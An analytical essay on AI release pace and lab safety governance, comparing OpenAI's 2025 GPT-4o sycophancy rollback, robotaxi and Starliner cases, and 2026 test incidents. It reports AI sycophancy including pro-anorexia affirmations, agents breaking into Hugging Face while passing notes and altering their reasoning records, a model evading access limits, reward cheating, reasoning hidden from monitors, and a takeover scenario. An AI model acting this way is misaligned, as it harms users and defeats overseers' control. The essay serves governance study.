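*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI says reinforced the value of iterative deployment. OpenAI gave some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Learning from use was valuable here, but it didn't require a public launch. OpenAI relied on monitoring and the power to stop the model, and a lab can have both while releasing very little.

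For frequent public release to make a lab safer, four things have to be true:

1. Problems show up in use that tests would miss.
2. They show up soon.
3. The harm in the meantime is small and reversible.
4. The lab acts on what it sees.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, at least for some problems. The other three are easier to judge by looking at a particular case, and OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one.

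### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

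OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In post-training, OpenAI uses several signals to score the model's answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

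The update then went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
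- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had been trained on the same kind of rating. People tend to reward flattery, so a more flattering model would probably have scored better. A longer or larger test would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

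OpenAI therefore launched the update because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". By its account, some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The New York Times reported in November 2025, based on interviews with employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found the update too eager to validate people and had set up a channel to discuss the problem. If so, this was close to the kind of launch Brundage objects to, in which the lab already knows about the flaw.

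OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, so the episode is weak evidence for the pressure explanation. Trusting a popular measure over people's judgement was enough to cause the mistake, and a lab that releases slowly could make the same one.

The repair was quick, and the whole episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI watched the update for two days and decided on Sunday that it was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

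OpenAI's quick withdrawal showed that its deployment capacity was excellent, but the decision to launch was a failure of governance, so neither alone shows how well the company was run. The speed of the withdrawal doesn't excuse the launch, because OpenAI already had a warning that it had time to investigate before the launch.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It also concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which counts against putting updates through fewer tests than new models. The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but he compared its later one to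 a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

The episode partly supports the learning explanation, because the problem surfaced within days and OpenAI acted on it. It is less clear that the harm was small. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already stopped taking medication or sent a furious message on the newer model's advice, and nobody has published a count of such cases. The earlier small trial exposed people to the same fault without revealing it. Wide release helped because people could post strange answers publicly and compare them. A volunteer trial that asked users to look for odd behaviour might have revealed the fault at much lower risk.

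### Robinson's objection

David Robinson thinks OpenAI relies far too much on fixing problems after release. Asianet Newsable reports that in his Atlantic essay he describes a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", and argues that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures". He accepts that the company has so far "thrived by trial and error". But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that the stakes of these inevitable failures grow as the technology improves. If he is right, a method that worked for weak models will eventually lead to an unacceptable failure, and the company won't be able to predict when from its earlier successes.

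OpenAI accepts much of this. Its July 2026 post says that failures that tests miss "may carry greater consequences" as models take on longer tasks. The disagreement is over whether a lab can keep each failure small by starting with a few users, watching closely and stopping in time.

Two recent failures that Robinson cites bear on that question. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, a model got around restrictions on its internet access. Both happened during testing or training, before any public release, so a slower release schedule wouldn't have prevented them. They are stronger evidence for Robinson than a bad launch would have been, because failures should have stayed small at that stage, but these reached other people's computers.

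Robinson would like labs to resemble nuclear power plants or busy airports, which he says have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that an ordinary human error doesn't lead to disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He wants labs to draw more on the safety expertise in such industries. He also wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems, so that models will "make safe choices when we aren't looking" (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

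Aviation and nuclear power also learned from failure. Aircraft engineers call their industry's early method "fly-fix-fly". After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons between them. These industries differ from AI mainly in what happens after a failure. Independent investigators publish the causes of an air crash, and regulators can then ground every aircraft of the same type. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI investigated itself and chose what to publish, and no other lab had to change anything.

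Robinson's second demand also shows the limits of the comparison with nuclear power. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor core will produce and build cooling to match, with spare pumps in case one fails, but nobody can yet calculate how a model will behave when it thinks it is unobserved. Robinson fears that models may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Several layers of defence help less if the same deception gets through all of them. His argument is therefore a stronger case for delaying more capable models until the science exists than for copying any particular procedure from a power station.

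Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and public release. These measures address the charge that OpenAI's test environments leaked, but not the departing staffer's objection that a lab shouldn't rely on finding problems as they arise.

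### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars provide a rough test of the disagreement, because three American companies put similar technology on public roads at different paces.

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in September 2016, less than two years after it set up the programme. An employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. When California revoked the cars' registrations because Uber had no testing permit, the company moved them to Arizona, which had few rules. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

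The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed. Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator was looking at her phone.

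The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators had contributed, and attributed both to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. It seldom checked its recordings of operators, and a few months before the crash it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Investigators could identify the inadequate safety culture without asking whether Uber was expanding quickly.

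Five days before the crash, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller warned executives by email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, The Information later reported. Road testing had revealed the problems quickly and with little harm, as the learning explanation predicts, but the company didn't act on them in time.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and was expanding to several other cities by 2023. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet in the city. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

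Cruise also handled the aftermath of the crash badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff tried to play the full video at these meetings but had internet trouble, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. The law firm found no proof that they meant to deceive, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

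A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise could correct its software through a recall, but the damage from how it handled the facts was harder to repair. If a company hides what went wrong, its engineers may still learn from it, but regulators and rivals don't, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the next version is safe.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the general public, in Phoenix. When it enters a city, its cars usually drive first with a specialist at the wheel, then carry employees without one, and later take paying customers. It kept most customers off freeways, where mistakes usually happen at higher speed, until November 2025, long after it had mastered city streets. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so anyone who judged its safety culture by its pace would have had to change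 their mind.

Waymo reported that, over 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, its cars had been in about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been on comparable roads, and about 80% fewer with any injury. These are the company's own calculations, though a journal has published a peer-reviewed version based on fewer miles. They don't yet show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

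Even Waymo had trouble teaching its cars the simple rule of stopping for school buses. In the autumn of 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, reported that its cars had repeatedly driven past buses stopped with lights flashing to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software in November, but the school district recorded more violations within days. In December the company issued a recall, which for driverless cars means a formal software correction. The district was still reporting violations in January, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

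The school buses' own cameras recorded the violations. Waymo's monitoring may have been good, but the schools probably wouldn't have made the same progress if they had depended on Waymo to report the violations. All the cars also ran the same software, so a fault would appear in all of them at once, as would a successful correction.

Waymo, the slowest starter, has the best record, which favours Robinson. But three companies are too few to establish a trend, and Waymo had more time and a very rich parent. The comparison gives less support to the idea that pace made the difference, because all three had chances to learn from small failures and responded differently. Uber ignored a direct warning, Cruise concealed part of what had happened, and Waymo kept trying to correct a fault that others had found. Waymo's staged approach also gave it longer to learn before a mistake could do much damage.

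### When learning by release works

Learning by release works best for faults that are common, visible and easy to undo, but a lab can usually find common faults without a full launch. If a fault affects one user in 1,000 each week, a one-week trial with 5,000 people should produce about five cases, with less than a 1% chance of producing none. If it affects one user in 10 million, the same trial has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a case, while a release to 500 million people would produce about 50 in the first week.

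As with the vaccines' side effects, wide release is better at finding rare faults, but it finds them only by letting them happen. This may be acceptable if a fault gives 50 people a ridiculous recipe. If a fault lets one user in 10 million build a biological weapon, the first case could be the disaster the lab hoped to prevent.

The lab must also be able to see the harm, and it may never find out that a model gave dangerous help to a single user. A model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check would be even harder to detect, because months of good behaviour in ordinary use would be weak evidence of what it would do given an unusual opportunity.

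Frequent release helps only when the lab can get feedback and act on it before the next launch. Some harms appear too slowly for that. If emotional dependence on a chatbot takes six months to become noticeable, and the lab releases a new model every two months, three more models will have come out by the time it learns that the first one was harmful. Releasing more often would increase that number.

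Finally, the lesson from a release has to apply to later models. Suppose a fault does one unit of harm in today's model and would do ten in the next. Counting only these harms, releasing today's model to find the fault is worthwhile if the lesson has more than a 10% chance of preventing the later harm and there is no less harmful way to learn it. This is a strong argument for releasing weak models early. The argument is weaker if new abilities bring new kinds of failure, as OpenAI found when tests designed for shorter tasks missed the misbehaviour of its long-running model.

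OpenAI has since moved some way towards its critics. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it proposed that labs should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. For the first threshold, it would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which a lab must be able to do to learn much from frequent releases.

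## Why slow public release need not mean good governance

If labs had to prove their safeguards before each capability threshold, as OpenAI has proposed, they would probably release new models less often, and outsiders would be right to take slowness for that reason as a good sign. But a lab might release just as rarely because its new model didn't work, or because it was using the model itself and had no plans to sell it.

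### Five reasons for a quiet calendar

| Why the lab is slow | What outsiders see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Caution: staff are fixing a safety problem | Long gaps, perhaps with a stated reason | Whether the tests changed anything |
| Technical trouble: the model isn't good enough | Long gaps, missed dates, vague reasons | Whether staff are rushing to catch up |
| Bureaucracy: approvals take months | Long gaps, even for trivial features | Whether reviewers ever refuse a release |
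| Too little money or computing power | Long gaps, usage limits, access for a few customers first | Whether the lab has also cut its testing |
| A choice to keep the model in-house | Long gaps, and sometimes results from a model nobody can buy | What staff already use the model for |

A delayed release is not always evidence of caution. In 2025 Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model, and the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That year OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was because the company had run out of graphics processors.

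Google kept its chatbot LaMDA mostly in-house in 2021 and 2022, when it had reasons to worry about false answers, its reputation and its search business. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned a "green lane" to get AI products through its reviews faster. The old reviews may have been needlessly slow, or Google may have become willing to accept more risk. An outsider who saw Google hold LaMDA back couldn't have known how cautious the company would remain once a rival released a chatbot.

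A lab will usually prefer to call a delay caution, because the other explanations are embarrassing. Spacecraft developers had the same preference, but investigators have since examined the records of one very slow programme.

### Starliner and Crew Dragon

After NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, it depended on Russia to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. In September 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to take over by 2017. Each company had to fly a test mission with at least one NASA astronaut aboard, and then between two and six regular missions. Because the companies had the same customer, job and starting date, their capsules make an unusually fair comparison.

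| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| First uncrewed test flight | December 2019 | March 2019 |
| First flight with astronauts | June 2024 | May 2020 |
| NASA certification for regular crews | Not yet | 2020 |
| Regular crewed missions launched by September 2026 | 0 | 12 |

NASA also paid Boeing almost $300 million above the contract's fixed price, and auditors criticised the payments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA “Overpaid” Boeing*.

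Starliner was late mainly because it kept failing. *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* recounts that a timing fault left the first capsule in the wrong orbit in 2019, and the capsule never reached the station. Stuck valves stopped a launch attempt in 2021. The second capsule arrived in 2022, but some of its thrusters failed on the way.

The third flight carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in its service module also leaked, according to SpaceQ (2026). NASA sent Starliner home empty, and another thruster failed during the descent. If its one remaining backup had failed too, a crew on board would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home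 on a Crew Dragon after 286 days on a trip planned to last about ten.

NASA published its investigation in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes its three root causes, all organisational. NASA was initially hands-off, so it knew too little about the capsule. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so thrusters operated outside the conditions they were qualified for. NASA's programme wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted greater risk. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

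The delays gave Boeing and NASA several extra years, but they didn't use that time to find out what was wrong. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that investigators of the earlier flights often stopped before they found even the direct cause, and sometimes identified the wrong one because they didn't follow the data far enough (Aerospace America).

One reason is that Starliner always seemed about to launch, so the programme was rushed even though it was slow. In the five years before the crewed flight, it spent 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch date. A team that expects to fly in four months won't begin a redesign that takes a year, even if the flight ends up three years late. The investigators found that always being close to launch had restricted work on reducing risk and worn people out. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Isaacman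 spoke of more than 30 launch attempts and the resulting "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". A single one-year postponement might have improved safety more than many short postponements that added up to a longer delay.

The debate about how to bring the astronauts home also went badly. Some people told investigators they felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. One said that opposing the majority was like "pushing a rock uphill". Even so, the debate stayed focused on crew safety, and NASA chose the safer way home. The programme was poorly governed, but it could still stop a dangerous flight once the danger was obvious.

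The investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before Isaacman took office, according to the dates in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Any bias he has from flying twice on Crew Dragon is therefore unlikely to have shaped their findings. He also blamed his own agency at least as much as Boeing. He classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the same category as the Challenger and Columbia disasters, but that category also covers any accident that costs more than $2 million. Boeing says it has made substantial progress on the technical faults and significant changes to its culture. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* reported in September 2026 that astronauts might fly on Starliner again in mid-2028.

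NASA's inspector general reached similar conclusions in a separate audit, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. According to the audit, NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had already flown. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules and didn't use its right to see data from Boeing's flight simulators. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, adds that those data included training failures. Steve Stich, NASA's manager for the programme, had admitted in 2020 that it was natural to spend more time on the supplier with the newer approach, SpaceX. A reputation for being established and careful can make an organisation less safe if its overseers relax because of it. Regulators could make the same mistake with an AI lab that seems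 unhurried.

### SpaceX's own record

Crew Dragon had serious faults too. An empty capsule exploded during a ground test of its escape thrusters in April 2019. In October 2024, after a failed Falcon 9 launch and another engine fault, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel told SpaceX to stay vigilant as it flew more often (SpaceNews). Nobody has published an inquiry into Crew Dragon's management as thorough as the one into Starliner's, because no Crew Dragon mission has gone wrong in the same way. Crew Dragon's meetings may have been calmer than Starliner's, but we can't tell that from its flight record.

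SpaceX has a poor record of protecting its workers. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes (2024), documented at least 600 injuries since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations. In 2022, the company's site near Brownsville, Texas, reported 4.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, six times the industry average. The rate rose to 5.9 in 2023, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Injury rates for Musk's SpaceX exceed industry average for second year* (2024). In 2025, it was still more than five times the average for comparable factories, according to a calculation that the federal workplace safety agency confirmed for Texas Observer's *Worker's Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*. A contractor's employee fell to his death at the site in May 2026.

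Current and former SpaceX employees told Reuters that tired, poorly trained staff routinely skipped basic precautions to meet Elon Musk's deadlines. Two said managers had cut back tests of individual engine parts because Musk wanted faster progress. A part with a known flaw then flew off during a pressure test and fractured a technician's skull. SpaceX didn't answer Reuters' questions, but it had told California's regulator that it tested the part amply.

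This is good evidence for the pressure explanation, but weaker evidence about Crew Dragon. Brownsville mostly builds Starship, a different vehicle, and another SpaceX site had an injury rate no higher than the industry average in 2022. Injury rates are also an unreliable guide to the safety of complex machinery. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken the falling injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe. An AI lab could likewise treat its staff well and test its models badly, or the reverse.

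Boeing's slowness was not evidence that it and NASA ran Starliner well, and SpaceX, which moved fast, had both a reliable capsule and a dangerous factory. Outsiders could at least watch both companies' flights, but an AI lab may begin its most important use of a new model months before the public sees it.

### What a lab does before it releases a model

A count of public releases doesn't show how a lab uses its models internally. Staff can use a finished model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The lab can also run it as an agent with access to internal systems.

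A long delay before release may hardly change how many models a lab releases. Suppose a lab finishes a model every two months and releases each one a month later, then decides to hold every model back for five months instead. After one longer gap, it again releases a model every two months. But by Little's law, the average number of finished, unreleased models has risen from 0.5 (½ × 1) to 2.5 (½ × 5), and the public is much further behind what the lab's staff can use.

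*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI systems that automate AI research, made this gap central to its story. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, turns the worry into an argument:

1. A lab uses a new AI for AI research, and the AI helps to build a more capable successor.
2. If that AI has goals its developers didn't intend, or serves only a few people, its successor may inherit those goals.
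3. By the time the lab considers releasing a successor powerful enough to seize control, it may be too late to stop it. The AI could behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and competition would push the lab to release it.
4. The most important safety checks therefore come before internal use.
5. Delaying public release leaves the best AI in a few hands. Outsiders get less time to study it, prepare for it or use it to defend themselves.
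6. So a lab shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

The author's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it publicly four months later. The author thinks Anthropic should have released the model soon after training, because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Not every delay that year was voluntary. The post also mentions US government restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

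Step 4 is persuasive even to people who doubt that an AI could seize control. A model with access to a lab's computers can do damage from the first day of internal use, so a check done only before public release comes too late to prevent it. But step 6 doesn't follow from step 4. A lab could add strict checks before internal use and also delay the release. Anyone who rejects that combination has to believe that the benefits of early release in step 5 outweigh its drawbacks.

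One of those drawbacks threatens the whole argument, because competitors can use a released model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. That speeds up the process the author fears and narrows the top lab's lead, which leaves it less room to slow down internally. The author calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release but guesses that the benefits are larger. Labs might block the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, but this would probably hinder outside safety researchers, whose work is one of the benefits in step 5.

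Misuse is the more familiar objection. The author concedes that delay probably reduces the danger from criminals and terrorists in the short term, but doubts that it helps in the long run. A lab can also give a model early to people who defend computer networks, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing. The author thinks such a limited release misses most of the benefits, partly because the public wouldn't learn what AI can do. That may be true, but public awareness seems a weak reason to release a model that could do serious harm. The author's views are tentative and, by the author's own account, could easily change.

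### The 2026 test incidents

The case for checks before internal use became much stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Gioino reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months, and that OpenAI later found they had broken into a second company.

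OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. This can be reasonable, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But it makes containment and monitoring more important. The test environment didn't contain the agents, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag what they were doing. Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack on the company before OpenAI did, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

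Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Those models ran without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) that Anthropic uses on its public versions. At both companies, the models under test lacked protections that the public versions had, even though they were asked to attack computer systems.

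Alan Chan, one of two researchers at the think tank GovAI who briefed Fortune, said that missing cyber safeguards and too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't tie the claim to a particular case. He also concluded more broadly that the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how they actually use the model. A system card can accurately describe a well-protected public product while staff run the same model with fewer protections.

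It may be hard to reconstruct such incidents afterwards. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague, said the agents at Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their own reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". If incidents are hard to reconstruct, a lab can't rely on learning from its mistakes afterwards, and needs someone to watch a risky test while it runs, with the power to stop it.

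Slower releases wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's incidents or the attack on Hugging Face, since all of them happened in testing. Competition may have made the testing careless, in which case a slower race might have helped indirectly. But the known facts point more directly to decisions unrelated to launch dates, such as who may run a test with safeguards off and who confirms beforehand that the models can't reach the outside world. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards.

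### Models too dangerous to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that some staff at the two companies doubt their strongest models can be released safely. Some of these staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for the doubts. Labs train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Both problems affect staff who use a model as much as they affect customers. Keeping a model in-house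 limits how many people could misuse it, but does much less to protect against a model that deceives its supervisors.

Some sources also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common these doubts are. But neither company denied in its reply that its staff had them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

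If the labs do keep their best models in-house, outsiders will get only occasional hints of what those models can do. Mills mentions one, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. The labs would also have a commercial reason to keep models in-house, since a model nobody else can use or copy gives its owner an advantage in building the next one. Fewer public releases could therefore reflect caution, a wish to stay ahead, or both.

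Anthropic told Axios that it had also delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. That kind of delay protects against the risks of internal use as well as release. But this one came so early that outsiders would probably never have noticed it if the company hadn't told them.

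## OpenAI's testing times, launches and pauses, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's employees have talked to reporters about its rushed launches for years, and in 2026 the company published long accounts of its own pauses. These sources make it the easiest frontier lab to follow over time. Following one lab avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies, but not all, because OpenAI's workforce tripled in a single year and several people who led its safety work in 2023 have left.

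### GPT-4 and the Bing test

OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it in March 2023, and critics of its later launches often cite this as the standard. But the best-documented breach of OpenAI's release rules also involved GPT-4.

OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its biggest investor. OpenAI said in October 2023 that either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, and that GPT-4 was the first model above that level. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing on users in India in 2022 without that approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. OpenAI gave the newspaper a general reply that it was proud of its safety record.

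Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a later Atlantic article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the summary, OpenAI's directors found that Sam Altman "had not been forthcoming" about several issues, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. The interview count covers the whole article, so it isn't a count of witnesses to the breach.

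GPT-4 had the longest evaluation period of any OpenAI model whose evaluation period is known, yet a partner gave users access to it before the safety board had approved it. The long evaluation was a sign of patience at OpenAI, but it didn't show that the two companies followed their own rules.

### GPT-4o and Jan Leike's resignation

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that, according to three anonymous people, safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. Staff did the tests in a single week, and the company sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

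The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days. Its unnamed sources said that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the persuasion risk "medium", a level at which the company's framework permitted release. The two accounts conflict, and outsiders don't have the analysis they would need to tell which is right.

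Four days after the launch, Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

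This is one person's testimony, but Leike gave it under his own name and had led the work he described. Ilya Sutskever, who ran the same team with him, left that week saying he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Sutskever may have been more diplomatic, since he had voted six months earlier to dismiss Altman, who was then reinstated. Leike's complaint was also about more than GPT-4o. A company could give every launch ample testing time and still neglect research on controlling much more capable systems.

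### Days to test o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, including o3. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of them, a current tester, as saying this was "when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

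The sources also had two complaints that more time alone wouldn't fix. One was that OpenAI had tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that developers then kept changing. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The other was about fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on specialised material. Someone who wanted a biological weapon might fine-tune a model on virology, so a tester who doesn't try this may underestimate the danger. OpenAI had said it would run such tests, but the sources said it had done so only on an older, less capable model. The company replied that no standard required them. Four days after the article, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework, and it released o3 the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the revised framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models,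 according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. He also welcomed the effort to update the framework.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the shorter tests, saying that automation had given the company a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, an outside evaluator, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

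Some testers had worked with early checkpoints and without fine-tuning before 2025. According to GPT-4's system card, the outside group that tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously had neither the final version nor the ability to fine-tune it. So GPT-4's longer testing window didn't guarantee better tests of every kind.

### Seven weeks to build Codex

Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who described OpenAI's rapid growth, gives a first-hand account of a fast launch in calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*. In the spring of 2025, about 17 people built Codex, the company's coding agent, in seven weeks. French-Owen returned early from paternity leave to join them, and worked until 11 or midnight most nights and on most weekends. The night before the launch, five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. deploying the software, and were back in the office for the announcement at 8.

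He remembers this as a highlight of his career and doesn't accuse anyone of skipping a safety test. But anyone working those hours would find it hard to welcome a problem on the last night.

He also writes that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading OpenAI's critics, and that many people worked on it. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and hidden instructions that trick a model. People also worked on theoretical risks, such as an AI that seeks power, but he didn't think they were the focus.

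French-Owen and Leike could both be right about the part of the company each knew, because Leike's team worked on the long-term risks that French-Owen thought received less attention. A year later, OpenAI's worst failures came from agents taking unauthorised actions, a problem closer to the work of Leike's team.

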